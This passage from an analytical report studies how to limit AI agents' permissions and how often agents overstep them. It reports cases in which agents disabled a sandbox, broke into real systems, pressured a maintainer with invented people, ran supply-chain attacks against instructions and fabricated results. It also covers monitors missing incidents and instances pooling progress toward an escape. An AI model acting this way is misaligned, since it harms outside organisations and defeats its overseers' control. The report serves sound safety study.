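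Even when tokens are short-lived, an attacker who steals the issuer's signing key can forge new ones. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers did this and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. A short-lived token can also be misused while it is valid, since five minutes is long enough to delete a database.

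### Delegation, spending limits and undoing mistakes

Agents often pass part of a job to another agent. CoSAI requires the second agent's rights to be no broader than the first's in the resources they cover, the actions they allow and the conditions attached. If the system that receives the request cannot express the narrower right, it should refuse the request. Otherwise, an agent with permission to read one customer's order might pass on permission to read every customer's order.

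Limits on amounts work in a similar way. A support agent that may refund up to $100 per order could still give away $100,000 by refunding 1,000 orders, so it also needs a daily limit, such as $2,000. A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake that software could otherwise repeat thousands of times a minute. CoSAI also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when its pattern of access looks abnormal.

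Where possible, the agent should make changes that somebody can undo. Thakker treats proposing a change and applying it as separate permissions, so an agent may prepare a change to a company's servers but must send it through the same review as a person's. Claude Cowork's users can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. An agent that can't delete files can still destroy their contents by overwriting them, unless the computer keeps earlier versions.

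Human approval makes most sense for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger or deleting data that has no backup.

### One repair under two sets of rights

Suppose a developer at an accounting-software company asks an agent to fix a bug in how invoices round sales tax. NVIDIA notes that coding agents run with the user's permissions and often inherit secrets the task does not require. The table compares what this agent might inherit with what it needs for the fix.

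| | Inherited from the developer | Worst outcome | Needed for the repair | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything on the developer's computer | Theft or loss of personal and company files | A fresh copy of one project | Loss of a copy that the company can replace |
| Code store | Direct changes to every project | Malicious code in every product | A proposed change to one project | A harmful change that the reviewer misses |
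| Customer data | The live database | Theft or deletion of all customer records | Invented invoices for testing | No harm to customers |
| Network | Any website | Any file the agent can read leaks out | One server for approved packages | A leak of this project's code through that server |
| Credentials | Permanent keys to several services | An attacker uses them for months | A token for this project, attached by a proxy | Misuse of this project until the token expires |
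| Releases | Publishing updates to customers | A harmful update reaches every customer | None | None |

If the agent keeps the inherited rights, one successful attack or bad decision could ruin the company. Under the narrower rights, the most serious remaining danger is the change the agent proposes. Once the company releases that change, it runs with the live product's rights, including access to customer data, so limiting the agent's rights does not contain a fault that passes review. The limits do make review manageable, because the reviewer can read one finished change instead of following every command that produced it.

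To enforce such limits, NVIDIA recommends four layers of rules. The first blocks access to certain files, even if the user approves it. The second lets the agent read and write freely within the project folder, except in configuration files. The third allows a short list of other actions that the job needs. The fourth requires the user's approval each time for everything else.

The operating system has to enforce these rules, because the harness can check only the command it starts. If that command runs the project's tests, and the tests start another program, the harness can't control what that program does.

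### Approval fatigue

Anthropic limits its agents according to how well users can judge the agents' requests. As of May 2026, its chat product ran code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files. Claude Cowork relies on a fixed boundary around the folders users share, because they may not understand a technical command. Claude Code's users usually understand such commands, so its first version needed their approval to write files, run commands or use the network, though it could read files freely.

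Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. In Anthropic's study of paid developers, most did not refuse an obviously dangerous command. This is better evidence of inattention than the 93% approval rate, because someone who carefully reads every request from a well-behaved agent will also approve nearly all of them.

NIST compares the problem of too many approval requests to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often teaches its user the same habit of approving requests just to end them, even when there is no attacker. Approval then no longer shows that the person understood the action, so it also loses its value as a record of responsibility.

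Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox for Claude Code, in which the agent may write inside the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. An agent that used to make 100 requests a day would make 16, few enough to read. But a developer running ten such agents would get 160 requests a day, more than the single agent made before the sandbox.

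The second remedy was to let auto mode decide instead of the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, where the agent does more than its user wanted. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of them overeager. Auto mode would block about eight of those ten and about 40 harmless commands. If a person had to review every block, about five in six would be false alarms, and fatigue could easily return. Anthropic therefore presents auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

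Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without asking about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Interrupting the agent when needed takes less effort than approving each step, but it depends on the user noticing that the agent has gone off course before it does damage.

NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned series of actions once. Like the plan-then-execute pattern, this should suit routine jobs better than repairing a program, where the user might have to approve several new plans in a row.

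NVIDIA insists on fresh approval each time because if a user once lets an agent edit a start-up file for a good purpose, a remembered approval could later let an attacker edit the same file. Asking each time seems to make approval fatigue worse, but the advice makes sense if the other rules already settle nearly everything, so that requests are rare.

At a Washington conference in October 2026, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted a human always in the loop, while a security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had enough staff to involve a person at every step, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. The two positions are compatible if people approve only the irreversible steps. If people had to approve everything, they would probably sign off on many steps without checking them carefully.

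### Standards in late 2026

Most of the technology for limiting an agent's permissions already exists. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program get limited access to an account without the account's password. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs, so it can be used to give each instance its own identity. A company using these standards still has to decide which rights a particular agent should have.

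NIST began work on that gap in February 2026 with a concept paper. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what actions it will need. They also asked how to prove that an agent has authority for a specific action, and how to link that action to the person who authorised it. NIST received about 650 responses. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says that the standards are much less mature than they usually are when his centre starts this kind of project. He also says that most respondents wanted to build on existing standards rather than replace them.

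*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, agents should have their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should not depend on what the model decides to try. NIST accepts that preventing confused deputies requires several of these principles together, and that current technology does not fully meet all ten. A practice guide with working examples is still to come.

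NIST's control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, are further behind. The project is called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In early December, NIST still listed the overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems as proposals. Its only detailed outline was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. Securing that kind of system is a different problem from securing an agent with access to a company's accounts.

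Other guidance can be used more immediately but is also voluntary. In March 2026, CoSAI approved a paper on agent identity and access, which includes the rules on specific rights and narrowing delegation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that NIST and two US security agencies published in October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. They include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and network access only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

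A company can therefore build a good permission system for its own agents today, but there is no finished government standard to check it against. Limiting permissions is harder when an agent contacts another company's service, as the gym case showed, because both companies have to understand and enforce the same limits.

### What tight limits cost

A tightly limited agent gets less done. Claude's chat product can do little damage to a user's computer, but it also cannot work on the files there or keep a workspace from one session to the next. Anthropic initially ran Claude Cowork's local tool servers inside its virtual machine, then moved them out because they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine updated, and sometimes needed to work with programs on the user's computer. The servers now run directly on that computer like any other software the user installs, so Anthropic depends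 on administrators to decide which ones to allow. Isolation also kept companies' security software from tracking the agent's activity. Administrators can retrieve logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Users can get around limits they find inconvenient. NIST has found that people commonly give agents their own passwords because this is the quickest way to start, and concludes that the "secure path" must also be the "easy path". If staff have to fill in a form and wait three days for a company's official agent to get access to a database, they may connect an unofficial agent using their own login. The company is then worse off than if it had given the official agent slightly wider access through a system it could monitor.

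It is hard to grant exactly the right permissions in advance. If the developer's agent finds that the rounding fault comes from a second project, it has to stop or ask for more access. The company could avoid the delay by granting access to every project upfront, but most repairs would not need it. A better compromise is to start with the permissions that similar repairs have used and add others only for the current task. The added permissions should expire automatically, because people seldom remember to remove access that isn't causing them trouble.

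Tight limits can also let an agent do more. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. It also says that a company can deploy an agent much more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can change the live one. For routine work, a limited agent that works alone for hours may well finish more than a powerful one that needs somebody to watch it.

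An agent may also try to remove its own limits. CoSAI cites a March 2026 test in which Claude Code got around a list of forbidden programs and, when its sandbox blocked the workaround, switched the sandbox off to continue. This is another reason to keep such controls where the agent can't change them.

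## How often does a single agent overstep its limits?

Most published rates come from tests of hacking skill. The tester gives an agent a target to break into and counts the runs in which the agent also does something nobody authorised. Testers usually switch off the classifiers that block hacking for ordinary customers, to see everything the model can do. The share of runs with a serious overstep ranges from one in 23,500 to 82% depending on the test, so a rate means little without the test conditions.

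### 122 runs with the internet on

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched the classifiers off. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, and none tried to break out.

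In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

Incidents occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 4.5% to 14%), but the rate varied widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five other models had no incidents in their combined 44 runs.

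The interval also assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not entirely independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. One overstep could therefore make the next one easier, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval.

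Mistakes in the test probably raised the rate. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could use the internet for. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. But other agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI has separately counted attempts to cheat, a broader category that covers any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and that every model AISI tested did so at least sometimes. Sol's cheating rate is about four times its rate in the July study, but that study recorded only one incident in 35 runs, which is too little for a firm comparison.

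### Opposite results for the same two models

AISI later simulated the open-source attack with an imitation internet and the classifiers off. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

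Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's own test, the opposite of AISI's result. OpenAI gave both models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the permitted targets. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

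Both results may be correct, but neither figure can serve as Astra's general rate of overstepping. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company has been expanding training that rewards models for stopping or asking when a task is broken or impossible, and has already used some of it in its next models. Astra may therefore have learned to stop in situations like those in OpenAI's test without becoming equally careful elsewhere. AISI also warns that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation.

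### Open doors and broken barriers

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs. In August it discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. This brought Anthropic's total to four incidents in seven runs.

All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Each exercise asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it open. An OpenAI model also reached a real website through a mistake in Irregular's test environment.

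| Model | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data at a company that shared the fictional target's name | The model recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The package store removed the package after about an hour |
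| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator rights on an outside machine and read one person's information | The run used up its token budget |
| OpenAI model | Exploited a website whose address matched the fictional target's name, and used credentials it found | Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI |

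The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run.

These agents could reach the internet without breaking through a barrier, whereas the agents that entered Hugging Face had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get online. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

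An agent's attack rate with an open internet connection is a poor estimate of its rate behind a barrier, because it measures how inclined the agent is to attack but not how well the barrier holds. Suppose an agent attacks outsiders in 20% of runs with the internet on, and gets through a closed barrier in 5% of the runs in which it tries. If it tried just as often with the barrier in place, it would attack outsiders in about 1% of runs.

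Operators should expect to leave some access open by mistake. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept the internet off for a later, harder test, but a setup error gave the models more access to the simulated network than intended. The test measured skill rather than overstepping. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none, so overstepping rates from the models of July 2026 may already be a poor guide to their successors.

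In a case outside these tests, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The case shows that such a break-in can happen, but nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many comparable runs had no break-in.

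### How much the instructions matter

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on those statements. It restarted models from points in the original transcripts and varied the evidence that the internet they were using was real. Mythos 5 acted much the same when that evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous.

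Prohibitions changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. In unmodified replays, the model interacted with the real company in about 69% of samples. Adding evidence that the business was real barely changed this rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and in nearly all of those samples the model only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

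An operator can therefore prevent some oversteps just by stating what is out of bounds. But Astra's attacks under AISI's rewritten instructions show that some models occasionally ignore even clearly stated limits.

Anthropic also built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5.

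An automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic expects these rates to be higher than those from a fixed test. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. This makes the comparison between models more useful than any single percentage, although Anthropic has doubts about the finer rankings too.

Mythos 5 also behaved poorly outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave it software and data engineering tasks that it could not finish without testing the limits of a simulated sandbox, and it tested those limits in 60% of runs. Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Ordinary engineers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, but Anthropic doesn't know how often.

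### Forty-four incidents without a denominator

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. The report collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and invented results.

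Of the incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests of the companies' models, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes most of the 24 public incidents happened in real use. This is good evidence that agents overstep their limits outside artificial tests.

The list cannot show how often agents overstep their limits. METR chose the 18 incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from a Google or Meta publication, which reflects what the companies publish more than how their agents behave.

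METR scored each incident for overreach and deception. Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on the list, and METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

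### A hundredfold reduction

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. With that reduction, a model that compromised infrastructure in one run in five would do so in fewer than one in 500.

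This is the best available evidence that rates from stripped-down tests overstate the danger of the finished product. The improvement came from ordinary software and instructions, not counting the classifiers that OpenAI also uses in its products. However, it is one company's result on one evaluation. A business that puts the same model into its own harness, with its own instructions, can't assume it will get the same reduction.

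### Three problems with the numbers

The choice of tasks can greatly change how often agents overstep their limits. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

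Suppose an agent oversteps in 20% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of others. If 22% of its tasks are impossible, as in a very hard test, it oversteps in about 4.5% of all runs. If only 1% are impossible, the rate is 0.3%. The same agent oversteps 15 times as often in the first case because more of its tasks are impossible.

Missed incidents, on the other hand, make the numbers too low. AISI noticed its July incident because a general security monitor flagged unusual traffic, not by watching the agents. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

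That is only partly reassuring, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Some misbehaviour may also be unusually hard to detect. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors of model reasoning on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing was real.

A test that finds no incidents leaves some uncertainty about the true rate, even if it would have caught every incident. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no incidents can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

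The five models with no incidents in AISI's July study had 44 runs between them. By this rule, their combined rate could still have been almost 7%, close to the 8% for the whole study. A tester needs about 1,500 runs without an incident to show that a rate is below one in 500, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. If the search catches only half of all incidents, the tester needs twice as many runs.

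The same caution applies to other reports of zero incidents. METR (2026) found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked outsiders during its evaluations. The strength of that result depends on how many runs METR scanned and how many of those gave the agent a real opportunity to hack an outsider.

### Which rate applies to ordinary use?

None of these rates applies directly to other deployments. AISI's 8% is a reasonable starting point for anyone planning to run similar models on difficult hacking tasks with internet access and no classifiers. An office assistant that summarises mail has easier tasks, more safeguards and no instruction to attack anything, so 8% would almost certainly be far too high an estimate of how often it takes severe actions.

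Anthropic's review has the advantage of covering many runs. Its rate of six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes runs in which the model never found a way onto the internet or didn't need one to solve its task. The rate may have been far higher in the few runs where Claude was stuck and had an open connection. The chance that an office agent breaks into a stranger's computer could therefore be higher or lower than one in 23,500.

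The closest figure from everyday work is the block rate for Anthropic's internal agents, about one action in 47,000. That rate is per action rather than per run, and it includes any false alarms but excludes whatever the monitor missed. Minor overreach seems much more common, judging by rates of up to 17.1% in Rashidi's survey.

Comparisons between models carry over somewhat better than absolute rates, though the conflicting results for Astra and Sol show that they don't always hold. OpenAI also tested the two in realistic browsing and office settings, and reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. This result is more relevant to somebody choosing an office agent than either model's record in a simulated attack, but it comes from the company that sells both models.

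An operator that needs to know how often its own agents overstep has to measure the rate on its own work. It could review a random sample of runs and mix in staged oversteps to see how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 80% of the staged cases and found no real ones in 3,000 runs, the operator could put the rate below about one in 800 runs, as long as the staged cases were as hard to spot as real ones. The operator would have to repeat the measurement after changing the model, the harness or the kind of work.

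## How does risk grow with the number of instances?

A failure that one agent would almost never cause can be routine in a large fleet. Suppose one run in 100,000 ends in serious harm, such as a break-in at an outside company, and an operator starts 30,000 runs a day. The operator should expect 0.3 such failures a day, or about two a week.

### Independent failures

Failures are independent if one failure doesn't change the chance of another. In that case, the formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, also gives the chance of at least one failure in *N* runs. If *p*, the failure rate per run, is one in 100,000, the operator's risk depends on the size of the fleet as follows.

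| Runs per day | Expected failures per day | Days with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 million | 30 | Practically all |

Several independent failures rarely happen at once. At 30,000 runs a day, the chance of four or more failures on the same day is about 0.03%, so such a day should occur roughly once in ten years. A small team could investigate each failure before the next one happened.

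Failures will be rare across the whole fleet only if the failure rate per run is very low. An operator that wants to average at most one failure a year needs a rate of about one in 11 million runs. To show by the rule of three that it had reached this rate, it would need about 33 million runs without a failure, which would take the fleet three years.

### One trigger, many failures

Now suppose the same fleet has no failures except on one day in 10,000, when something the instances share makes 10% of them fail. The average is still 0.3 failures a day, but all 3,000 failures happen at once. Independent failures would never produce such a day in practice.

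Whether this is worse than 3,000 failures spread over 27 years depends on the harm. Failures that happen together are easier to notice, and one repair may stop them all. But a team that can handle a few incidents a week can't handle 3,000 in an afternoon, and the victims may all need the same outside experts at once.

A shared trigger also makes past experience misleading. The operator in this example has a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a failure. If it then applied the rule of three to its 11 million clean runs, it would put the failure rate below one in 3.65 million, when the true average is one in 100,000. The estimate would be wrong because it counts every run as separate evidence. The operator has observed only 365 days on which the trigger could have occurred, so it can rule out only a trigger that occurs more often than about one day in 120.

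### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers know this problem from backup equipment. Suppose a plant needs one pump and has two, each of which fails one time in 1,000 when started. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a million. But a flooded room or a badly written maintenance manual could disable both.

In the beta-factor model, a share of each component's failure probability, called β (beta), comes from common causes, and the rest is independent. If two pumps each fail one time in 1,000 and β is 10%, a common cause disables both one time in 10,000. That is about 100 times as often as the one-in-a-million estimate that treats their failures as independent. A third pump would hardly help, because the common cause would disable it too.

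The model is popular partly because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. Its main simplification is that it assumes a common cause always disables every component in the group, as described in PTC's engineering software documentation (*Beta Factor Model*). For the fleet of 30,000, a β of 10% would mean 0.27 independent failures a day and the failure of every instance on one day in a million.

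That is too crude for agents, since few triggers would affect all of them. Atwood's *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers a model in which a shock can disable only some components. This model fits the example above, in which a shock occurs on one day in 10,000 and each instance then has a 10% chance of failing.

Risk assessments for nuclear power plants now mostly use models more detailed than the shock model (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*). These models distinguish events that disable two components from those that disable three, four or more. Making these distinctions is manageable for a handful of pumps but not for 30,000 instances, so the shock model seems a better starting point for a fleet.

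### What instances have in common

To find common causes of failure, engineers ask what the components share, such as a design, a maintenance crew or a room. Instances of one agent share more than most machines do.

| Shared item | How many instances could fail at once | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Text that misleads one instance misleads most others | How many instances read the text |
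| Harness | A bug lets commands run without a check | How many instances use that version |
| Update | A new model or setting changes behaviour overnight | Updating a few instances first |
| Input | A popular package or web page carries planted instructions | Versions that somebody has checked |
| Outside service | An outage makes ordinary tasks impossible | How many tasks need that service |

The number of failures depends on how many instances encounter the trigger and how many of those fail. If 12% of the fleet installs a poisoned package and the attack succeeds against 80% of those instances, about 10% of the fleet fails. The operator can measure the attack's success rate in advance by exposing test instances to the trigger, as Anthropic did with the credential-stealing prompt.

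Instances with the same weights don't always act alike. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and each instance has a different task in its context. Even in Anthropic's replays of a single incident, Claude Opus 4.7 did not always do the same thing. This randomness reduces the number of instances that share a failure, but the failure can still affect most of a large fleet.

An outage could do damage without any attacker. Suppose, as before, that an agent oversteps in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 20% of impossible ones. On a normal day, a fleet of 30,000 would overstep 30 times. If a broken package server made half of the tasks impossible, the same fleet with the same model would overstep about 3,000 times.

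### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The obvious remedy is to make the components different. In N-version programming, several programmers write separate versions of a program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Backup hardware helps because parts wear out at different times, but software doesn't wear out, so N-version programming depends on the programmers making different mistakes.

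*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested program.

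Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics, but rounding on a computer can make the results differ. Neither mistake came from the specification. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard, and programs from both universities shared some faults.

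Knight and Leveson's counts suggest that voting helps a good deal. An average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. If three programs chosen at random had voted, at least two would have been wrong on about 37 cases in a million, so the vote would have failed about one-nineteenth as often as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million. A designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the vote's failure rate more than thirtyfold.

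The experiment covered one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

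Cost used to be the other objection to N-version programming. Language models have now made extra versions of a program cheap, and people have begun to experiment with the method again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But 27 versions from one model may well vary less than 27 versions from 27 students, because the same misconceptions affect every version the model writes.

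### How far does a mix of models help?

An operator could instead run its instances on models from several companies. This helps only as far as the models have different weaknesses, and the evidence so far suggests that they share many. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are systematically correlated across models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a larger scale, mainly with two public collections of test results. For pairs of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

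| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. An operator that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than it expects. One pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

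Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere, but the 20 rankings were far from independent opinions.

Voting among models can even be less accurate than using one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. These shared errors are probably not the whole explanation, since a vote that weights weak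 and strong models equally can do worse than the best model even if their errors are uncorrelated.

None of these studies measured whether agents overstep their limits together. Different models' mistakes about law or history may be more alike than their reactions to a planted instruction, because models learn facts from much the same text but go through different safety training. The large differences between models in tests of prompt injection and overstepping give some support to this idea.

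Even if the weaknesses do differ, a mix has a cost. Suppose that each of two models falls for 10% of possible attacks.

| Fleet | Attacks that work on some instances | Attacks that work on all instances |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Two models with unrelated weaknesses | 19% | 1% |
| Two models with mostly shared weaknesses | 14% | 6% |

A mix of models therefore protects against losing the whole fleet but gives an attacker more ways to take over some of it. If each instance can reach the customer database, the attacker needs to take over only one, so the operator is safer running only its most resistant model. A mix makes more sense when one model checks another's work, because the attack has to work on both. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that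 makes the same mistake marks it as correct. Using a checker from another company should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

Changing the model also doesn't protect against a fault in the harness, a poisoned package or a stolen administrator password. An operator that wants real variety has to review everything its instances share and decide which parts it has the resources to duplicate.

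### When instances work together

In the examples so far, *N* instances do *N* times the harm of one on average. If instances cooperate, their combined harm can be much greater than that.

Suppose an agent must get past four obstacles in a row to escape, and has a 10% chance of passing each one. Working alone, it succeeds one time in 10,000. Separate instances must each clear all four obstacles unless they share what they learn, in which case every instance can start from the furthest point any of them has reached.

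| Instances | Chance of an escape if they work separately | Chance if they share results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.99% |

This table assumes that the instances' attempts at each obstacle are independent. Instances with the same weights may all get stuck in the same place, so they would gain less from working together than the table shows. Their shared blind spots make them worse at searching as a group, as well as at checking each other. Instances with different tools or information would gain more.

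Instances can cooperate without making a plan or exchanging messages. Agents in AISI's July 2026 tests used what an earlier agent had left on GitHub. That month, OpenAI's agents exchanged findings on an improvised message board. Instances can also split a job so that each part stays under a limit, which is why a cap on outbound data has to cover the whole cluster.

More instances don't always mean more harm. A hundred agents that copy the same secret file do little more damage than one, and agents that attack the same server may interfere with each other. For each kind of harm, the operator has to ask what a group could do that a single instance could not.

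### The case that numbers alone are dangerous

Several writers argue that a very large group of human-level agents could be dangerous even if none of its members had more than human ability. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, described four advantages that software minds would have in working together:

- They can copy themselves as fast as they find hardware, whereas a person takes two or three decades to become productive.
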